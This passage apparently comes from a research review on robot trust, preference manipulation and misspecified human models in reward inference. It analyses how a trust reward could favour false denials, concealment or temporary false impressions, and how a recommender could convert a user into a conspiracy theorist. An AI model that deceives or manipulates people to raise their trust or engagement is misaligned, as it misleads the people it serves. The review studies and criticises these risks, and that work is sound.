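Whether a reward for trust makes a robot honest depends on what makes people trust it. In the search mission, people learn at every site whether the advice was right, so the robot can earn trust only by being right, and rewarding trust rewards accuracy. In the card game, players often don't find out, and the same kind of reward favours concealment.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* offers some evidence from real people, though only 16 of them. They chose between sending a robot to deliver medicine by itself and steering it by hand. After a failed delivery, the robot gave one of four responses. The fitted chances of high trust afterwards were:

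| Response | Trust was high | Trust was low |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

The study advises against denials that are false, but a reward for trust would favour them with anyone who still trusted the robot.

In this task, a robot that kept people's trust high would have lowered their scores. The robot succeeded in 75% of its deliveries, earning 50 points for a success and losing 100 for a failure, which averages 12.5 points. Steering by hand always earned 30. People with high trust nearly always sent the robot by itself, while those with low trust did so about half the time. The points don't account for the effort of steering, though.

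Rewarding the robot for calibrated trust avoids this particular problem. Guo and colleagues (2023) suggest rewarding it whenever trust moves towards a target $t^*$ and penalising it otherwise, but they didn't simulate this version. If the target matches what the robot can do, the robot gains nothing by making people trust it too much.

However, someone has to set the target, which requires knowing how reliable the robot is at each task and how ratings of trust correspond to reliability. In the Beta model, experience alone can leave trust at 0.67 for a robot that succeeds 80% of the time. A robot with a target of 0.8 would have to raise trust by some other means, and the reward doesn't require those means to be honest. Potential-based shaping rewards only the trust that remains at the end, so a robot could also benefit from a false impression for most of a mission and correct it just before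 the finish.

### Forbidding some kinds of influence

A designer can also rule out influence directly. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for systems that can change the preferences they serve, and find a flaw in each. In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Under his original preferences, each exposure to conspiracies scores −100 points, but once he believes in them, each scores 100. A system that maximises the ratings he gives at the time will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that serves only his initial preferences won't convert him, but it will keep him a conspiracy theorist if he starts out as one.

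Carroll and colleagues also try a constraint under which a person's preferences must develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, doing nothing is then the only optimal policy. A similar constraint on trust would be even harder to meet, since the robot at the table changes a person's trust just by clearing a bottle in front of them. A more permissive rule allows influence if every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction. This would permit teaching that all those versions agree is helpful, but in Bob's case it still permits only inaction.

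Shorter planning gives a robot less reason to influence someone's later trust, but it doesn't prevent manipulation that brings an immediate reward. In the search mission, even a robot that faces only one site misleads a distrustful person who does the opposite of its advice. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar effect with clickbait, which raises engagement now but damages trust later, so only a system with a long horizon would avoid it.

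A softer restriction is to limit how much the system may influence a person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping both the total shift in a person's preferences over a period and the shift in any single step. It accepts that preferences change naturally, and targets large or rapid shifts driven mainly by the system. These caps permit ordinary interaction, but the size of a change in trust is a poor guide to whether the influence was wrong. Someone who sees the robot break a glass should be free to change their mind about it quickly. A false denial may work by preventing such a change, so a cap would not catch it.

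*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against a general ban on systems changing people's preferences, because people often consent to it. It proposes that systems learn meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes permissible change from manipulation. For example, a stroke patient might agree to a rehabilitation robot that sometimes withholds help so that they do more of the exercise themselves, which is one of the uses Losey and Sadigh have in mind. The patient would have to agree beforehand, because people can also approve of manipulation after it has changed them, as Bob does once converted.

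A narrower rule would forbid the robot from giving advice it expects to be wrong. In the search mission, this would remove the manipulation completely. According to the simulation's figures, it would improve the result if distrustful people ignore advice and worsen it only if they do the opposite of what the robot recommends. Compliance is also easier to check than an effect on someone's mind, because it depends only on what the robot estimated and what it recommended. But the rule wouldn't cover the robot with the plates, which never makes a false statement.

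### Disclosing limits

A robot that tells people what it does badly also changes their trust, but it does so with true information that they can use as they see fit. Of these experiments, the delivery study comes closest to testing this, although its robot explained failures only after they happened. The long explanation led more people to lose their high trust than a denial did, but in that task, losing some trust brought people closer to the choice that earned more points.

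Openness can be a disadvantage when people and robots want different things. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove in a simulator while an automated car tried to merge in front of them, 20 times with each of three versions of the car. One version behaved predictably and signalled that it would give way. Another was deliberately unpredictable, to keep drivers cautious. The third switched to unpredictable behaviour when too many merges had failed or drivers seemed to expect it to yield.

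The median trust rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5 for the predictable car, 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for the one that switched. But over repeated merges, drivers learned to take advantage of the predictable car and increasingly refused to let it in. The switching car discouraged this about as well as the unpredictable one, though people found it less comfortable and harder to anticipate than the predictable car.

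Unlike the unpredictable car, the predictable one also gave way. Mun and colleagues tried a predictable but assertive car in simulation, and the simulated drivers blocked it just as much. However, the researchers had programmed those drivers to become aggressive whenever they were sure what the car would do. No real person drove against such a car, and someone who knows that a car will merge regardless might well let it in.

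The drivers also gained by exploiting what they knew, because they and the car were competing for the same stretch of road. At the table, the person and the robot share the points, so a person who knows that the robot drops glasses has no reason to exploit that and can carry the glasses themselves.

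## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

In Kwon and colleagues' laboratory study, people built the stable tower of cups in 75% of trials, although the unstable one earned slightly more points on average. Suppose a robot doesn't know the points and must infer from these choices how much people value each tower. Under the noisy-rational model with $\theta = 1$, odds of three to one imply that people value the stable tower $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ units more. This estimate reproduces the 75% exactly, so the robot can't detect from these choices that it is wrong.

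Then someone glues the cups of the unstable tower together, so it earns 105 points every time, compared with 20 for the stable tower. Most people would presumably switch. The robot still predicts that they will build the stable tower three times out of four, because its model treats their caution as a preference for that tower.

Researchers call a human model misspecified when it doesn't match how people actually behave. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, point out that the reason to infer a reward, instead of just copying what people do, is to use it in situations that differ from the original one. A wrongly inferred preference can go unnoticed until the reward is used in a new situation.

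### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from biases

At least three accounts of the cup builders fit the data equally well:

| What the person wants | How they choose | Chance of the stable tower |
|---|---|---|
| The stable tower, by 1.1 units | They usually pick what they want | 75% |
| The unstable tower, by 1.1 units | They usually pick what they don't want | 75% |
| Neither | They pick the stable tower three times in four out of habit | 75% |

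The noisy-rational formula contains only the product of $\theta$ and the reward, so reversing the sign of both leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged. More trials would make the 75% estimate more precise but would not help distinguish between the accounts.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that choosing the simplest combination of goals and biases doesn't settle the matter. In the cup example, the second account differs from the first by two minus signs and the third needs no reward at all, so neither is much more complicated than the first.

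Extra assumptions can help. Assuming that people usually choose what they want rules out the second account. If how much people like a tower doesn't depend on how likely it is to collapse, researchers can separate taste from caution by changing that likelihood. And if people have the same biases in different tasks, researchers can measure those biases in tasks where the rewards are known and use the measurements in tasks where they aren't. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and others (2019) tried to learn biases from demonstrations on several similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Someone has to judge whether these assumptions are reasonable, because the choices alone can't confirm them.

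### When a small modelling error stays small

No human model will ever be perfect, so Hong and colleagues ask whether a nearly correct one gives a nearly correct reward. Their learner describes the reward by a list of numbers $w$ and picks the values that make the person's actions most probable under its human model. They measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred values $\hat w$ and the true ones $w^*$, and the error in the model as the KL divergence between the person's policy $\pi_H$ and the assumed policy $\hat\pi$.

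They first prove a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a dial. For any human model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, a person could exist who stays within this limit in every state, but for whom the squared error in the reward is more than half of its largest possible value. The observed actions are even this person's most likely ones.

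In their example, the learner sees someone turn a dial to its highest setting and infers that high settings give more reward. In fact, low settings give more reward, but when that is the case, this person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in a tiny range around the one the learner saw. The range has to be tiny to keep the divergence small. With a divergence of 0.01, for example, the person can land in that range only about once in 2,000 choices.

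 Hong and colleagues themselves consider such a person contrived and the data unrepresentative.

Their positive result says that, under certain conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat w - w^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_H \,\|\, \hat\pi)\big]$$

Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the squared error. The conditions are:

- Only one set of reward values fits the person's behaviour best.
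- The policies are strongly log-concave. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward values, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least $c$. An action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises can't become more attractive again as it rises further.
- The error is an average over the datasets that the person might produce, so a rare unlucky dataset counts for little.
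- The divergence is an average over the states that the person visits, given their true reward.

With unlimited data, a short argument gives the same bound. The learner's loss is the average of $-\ln\hat\pi$ over the person's actions. This loss has curvature of at least $c$, so it is at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\hat w - w^*\|^2$ higher at the true reward than at the inferred one. No model predicts the person better than the person's own probabilities do, so the loss at the true reward exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most the divergence. Hong and colleagues require both the person and the model to be log-concave, but this argument requires only that the model is, and a designer can check that.

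In the cup example, if one point is one unit of reward, the true difference between the towers is −1. The robot infers +1.1, a squared error of 4.4. At the true reward, the model predicts the stable tower 27% of the time instead of 75%, a divergence of 0.50. The curvature between −1 and +1.1 is at least 0.19, so the bound is about 5.3. The squared error is within this bound, as the theorem guarantees, but the model is so inaccurate that the bound is too large to rule out the robot getting the preference backwards.

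Log-concavity can also fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up from the centre is best if a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Seeing someone go up is then evidence for both low and high values of the reward.

They also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases, such as discounting the future too heavily. These limits are very loose. With five actions, a top reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 for the model and 0.97 for the person, the formula allows a divergence of up to 500, a thousand times the divergence in the cup example. The experiments are therefore a better guide to the likely size of errors.

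In one set of experiments, simulated people crossed a grid towards a goal worth 3 points, past lava and a nearer stopping place worth 1. The learner had to infer the goal's value. The people slipped in a different direction 30% of the time. Some underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and stopped early. In another set, simulated pilots played Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing video game, and the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. Some pilots misjudged their thrusters and others were still learning. In all the tests, small divergences between the model and the person went with small errors in the inferred reward.

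Hong and colleagues then collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a single network to imitate all ten people and treated it as the human policy. As the learner's model came closer to this policy, its estimate of the pad's position improved. But the researchers made the better models by mixing the network with a near-optimal pilot, which guaranteed that the models moved directly towards the human policy. Researchers who improve a model in practice don't have the correct policy to mix in. Every test also had only one unknown number, whereas a household robot would have to infer many.

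### Why Skalse and Abate disagree

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a learner with unlimited data is certain to find a reward that ranks policies correctly. With the noisy-rational model, it is certain to rank all policies correctly only if the mistake is in $\theta$, because such a mistake just rescales the rewards. The learner still identifies the best policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The cup builders don't meet this condition, since they usually choose the tower with the lower average. A model that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any misspecification, and none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about how actions affect the world.

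Skalse and Abate had presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a similar ranking of policies. Their 2024 paper proves there is no such guarantee. It measures the distance between two reward functions by removing everything that can't affect how they rank policies, then rescaling what is left to a standard size. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the distance isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5.

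Suppose someone can go straight to a destination or stop on the way. Add a bonus of 95 for going to the stop and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two cancel exactly, so a learner that assumes 0.95 can't infer from behaviour whether the reward includes them. With a factor of 0.94, the bonus and penalty make the detour worth 1 point more. If they are a hundred times larger, they make it worth 100 points more, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

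A wrong belief about how actions affect the world causes the same problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery floor, where someone who tries to go right moves straight right or diagonally to either side with equal probability. A reward of 1 for every move averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for moving straight and 2 for each diagonal. On a floor that isn't slippery, the first reward favours going right and the second discourages it. The glued cups are similar, because changing the odds reveals a difference that couldn't be seen in the original choices.

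The two groups' results are compatible because they answer different questions:

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | A family with one best-fitting member | Any reward function, unless restricted |
| Error in the reward | Squared distance between the values | Change in how policies rank |
| Guarantee | On average over datasets | For every possible reward |

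The choice of error measure matters even with two options. If the true difference in reward is 0.01 and the learner infers −0.01, the squared error is only 0.0004, but the learner prefers the wrong option. With $\theta = 1$, these differences correspond to the person choosing the better option 50.25% and 49.75% of the time, so even a tiny modelling error could cause this reversal. Multiplying every reward by 100 produces a large squared error but leaves every ranking the same.

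Hong and colleagues' conditions also exclude the detour example, because there is no single best fit when two different rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have such rewards, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds. But their own analysis considers the worst case, in which one bad pair of rewards rules out a guarantee, and they acknowledge that a learner might do well for most rewards.

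A designer can rule out strange bonuses and penalties by restricting the rewards the learner considers, as in Hong and colleagues' grid, where only the goal's value was unknown. This works only if the true reward is among those that remain. For example, a table-clearing robot that considers only breakages and lost time will misread someone who also minds the noise.

### Options the person never considered

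A learner can model correctly how people choose and still be wrong about which options they had noticed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that they like flashy packaging.

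Suppose the robot thinks the shopper is equally likely to prefer the flashy packet by 2 units or the cheap one by 2 units. With $\theta = 1$, seeing the shopper buy the flashy packet raises the probability that they prefer it from 0.5 to 0.88. If the robot knew that the shopper had noticed only that packet, the probability would stay at 0.5, since they would have bought it either way. The same mistake can occur with interventions, because an operator who lets a robot continue may approve of its action or may not have seen it in time.

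Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of this error with simulated people who demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew which routes the person had considered, so negative regret means the error helped.

| Could the person choose the best route? | Routes the robot thought they considered | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
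| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some added | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so the mistake often made no difference to the robot's behaviour. The large average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In these cases, the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad. The robot's set of assumed options left out the even worse route they had rejected and included several good ones that were not available. The robot therefore inferred that the person wanted long routes with a lot of lava.

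If the robot's list includes everything the person considered, the chosen route can't be the worst on the list, unless it was the only route they considered. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, and checking the list with the person. But assuming too many isn't always safe, as the peanut example shows. In another test, simulated people considered only routes that ended at the goal, because they took "goal" to mean the end. The robot wrongly assumed they had rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether, which led to a regret of 0.67.

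### When a known bias helps

Hong and colleagues report a finding by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) that a learner can infer an irrational person's reward better than that of someone who behaves optimally, if it knows what kind of irrationality the person has.

A short-sighted person's choice can reveal more about what they value than the choice of someone who chooses perfectly. For example, suppose a person can take 1 point now or a larger prize in ten steps, and the learner starts with a range of 2 to 20 points for what the prize is worth to them. With a discount factor of 0.98, a person who chooses perfectly waits for any prize above 1.2 points, so seeing them wait doesn't narrow the range. A short-sighted person with a discount factor of 0.8 waits only if the prize is worth more than 9.3 points, so their choice narrows the range considerably.

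However, the learner has to account for the person's short-sightedness. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the person takes the 1 point, it will infer that the prize is worth less than 1.2 points to them, when it could be worth 9.

### Testing a planner on its own assumptions

Many planners that use a human model face their first test in simulation, with simulated people who follow that same model. Such a test is circular. If $\pi_M$ is the best policy for people who follow model $M$, and $V_M$ is the average reward with such people, then by definition

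$$V_M(\pi_M) \ge V_M(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

If the planner has found the best policy for $M$, no other policy can beat it in a simulation where people behave as $M$ predicts, however poorly $M$ describes real people. Such a simulation can reveal programming errors and show how much the policy would gain if the model were true, but not whether the model is true. In Guo and colleagues' simulated search mission, one robot's model assumed reverse psychology and the other's assumed that people would ignore the robot. Each robot did better than the other when the simulated people matched its model.

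Testing each policy with simulated people who follow a different model is more informative, because it shows how much worse the policy would perform if the assumed model were wrong. But researchers still have to choose the alternative models, and real people may not resemble any of them.

### Language models as simulated people

Language models could provide simulated people who don't follow the planner's formula. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had models play games from behavioural economics as 53 invented characters, and compared the results with earlier studies of people. In the trust game, a player receives \$10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The partner receives three times that amount and may send some back. In the dictator game, the partner can't send anything back. In the lottery games, the player chooses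 between a fixed sum and a 46% chance of a better payoff, with the outcome decided either by a partner or by luck.

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sent, partner can repay | \$6.0 | \$6.9 |
| Average sent, partner can't repay | \$3.6 | \$6.3 |
| Took the chance on a partner | 54% | 72% |
| Took the chance on luck | 29% | 21% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 behaves much like people, but the effects they report match in direction and not in size. The possibility of repayment raised the amount people sent by \$2.40 and the amount GPT-4 sent by \$0.60. GPT-4's preference for relying on a partner over luck was about twice as large as people's. Telling GPT-4 that its partner was a woman instead of a man raised the amount it sent by \$0.76, more than the possibility of repayment did.

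GPT-4 responded to risk more accurately. In another game, players could keep \$10 or trust a partner, which gave them \$15 if the partner cooperated and \$8 if not. Trusting pays more on average when the chance of cooperation is above 29%. GPT-4 became more willing to trust as this chance rose, and its curve was closer to people's than that of any other model tested. Some smaller models hardly responded to the chance. Xie and colleagues had seen three patterns in people, including a stable relation between the amounts sent and returned. Over repeated rounds of the trust game, each pattern appeared in at least 14 of 16 pairs of GPT-4 players, but in only 7 to 10 pairs of GPT-3.5 players.

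These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The games are also well known, and the human results may have been in the models' training data. The more serious limitation for a robot at a table is that the games measure whether someone expects a stranger to be generous. A planner must predict how people react when a machine drops a glass, and a model could match the human results in the games but still mispredict those reactions.

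### Richer models, several models or a question

A more detailed human model can help when it captures the bias that matters. Kwon and colleagues' risk-aware robot got in people's way less often, and Hong and colleagues report that Reddy and others (2018) inferred rewards more accurately by also learning people's false beliefs about the physics of a task. But each additional parameter can also be wrong, and Skalse and Abate show that a small mistake in a parameter can remove any guarantee.

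A robot can also consider several models at once. Suppose it gives equal probability to two models: people like the stable tower, or they dislike risk. Both predict the original choices, but once the cups are glued, the first predicts that people will build the other tower 25% of the time and the second that they will almost always build it. If someone builds the other tower once, the probability that they simply like the stable tower falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and if they do so again, to 0.06. The robot recovers quickly if one of its models is roughly right and the situation changes so that the models predict different choices. If every model makes the same false assumption about which options people noticed, the robot will become confident in the wrong answer.

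The robot could instead ask people which tower they would build if neither could collapse. Their answers would separate preference from caution before anyone glued the cups. Freedman and colleagues similarly proposed checking the options with the person, but they didn't test this. Srinivasan and Thomason's study offers some indirect evidence for asking, since their assistant relied on people's own ratings of their trust, and behaviour alone was a poor substitute.

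These results come from different tasks and measures, so they don't show which remedy works best. Asking people also relies on a model of them, because the robot has to assume something about how their answers relate to what they want. People may not know what they would do with a tower they have never built, and raters who miss a persuasive error will sincerely say the wrong answer is better.
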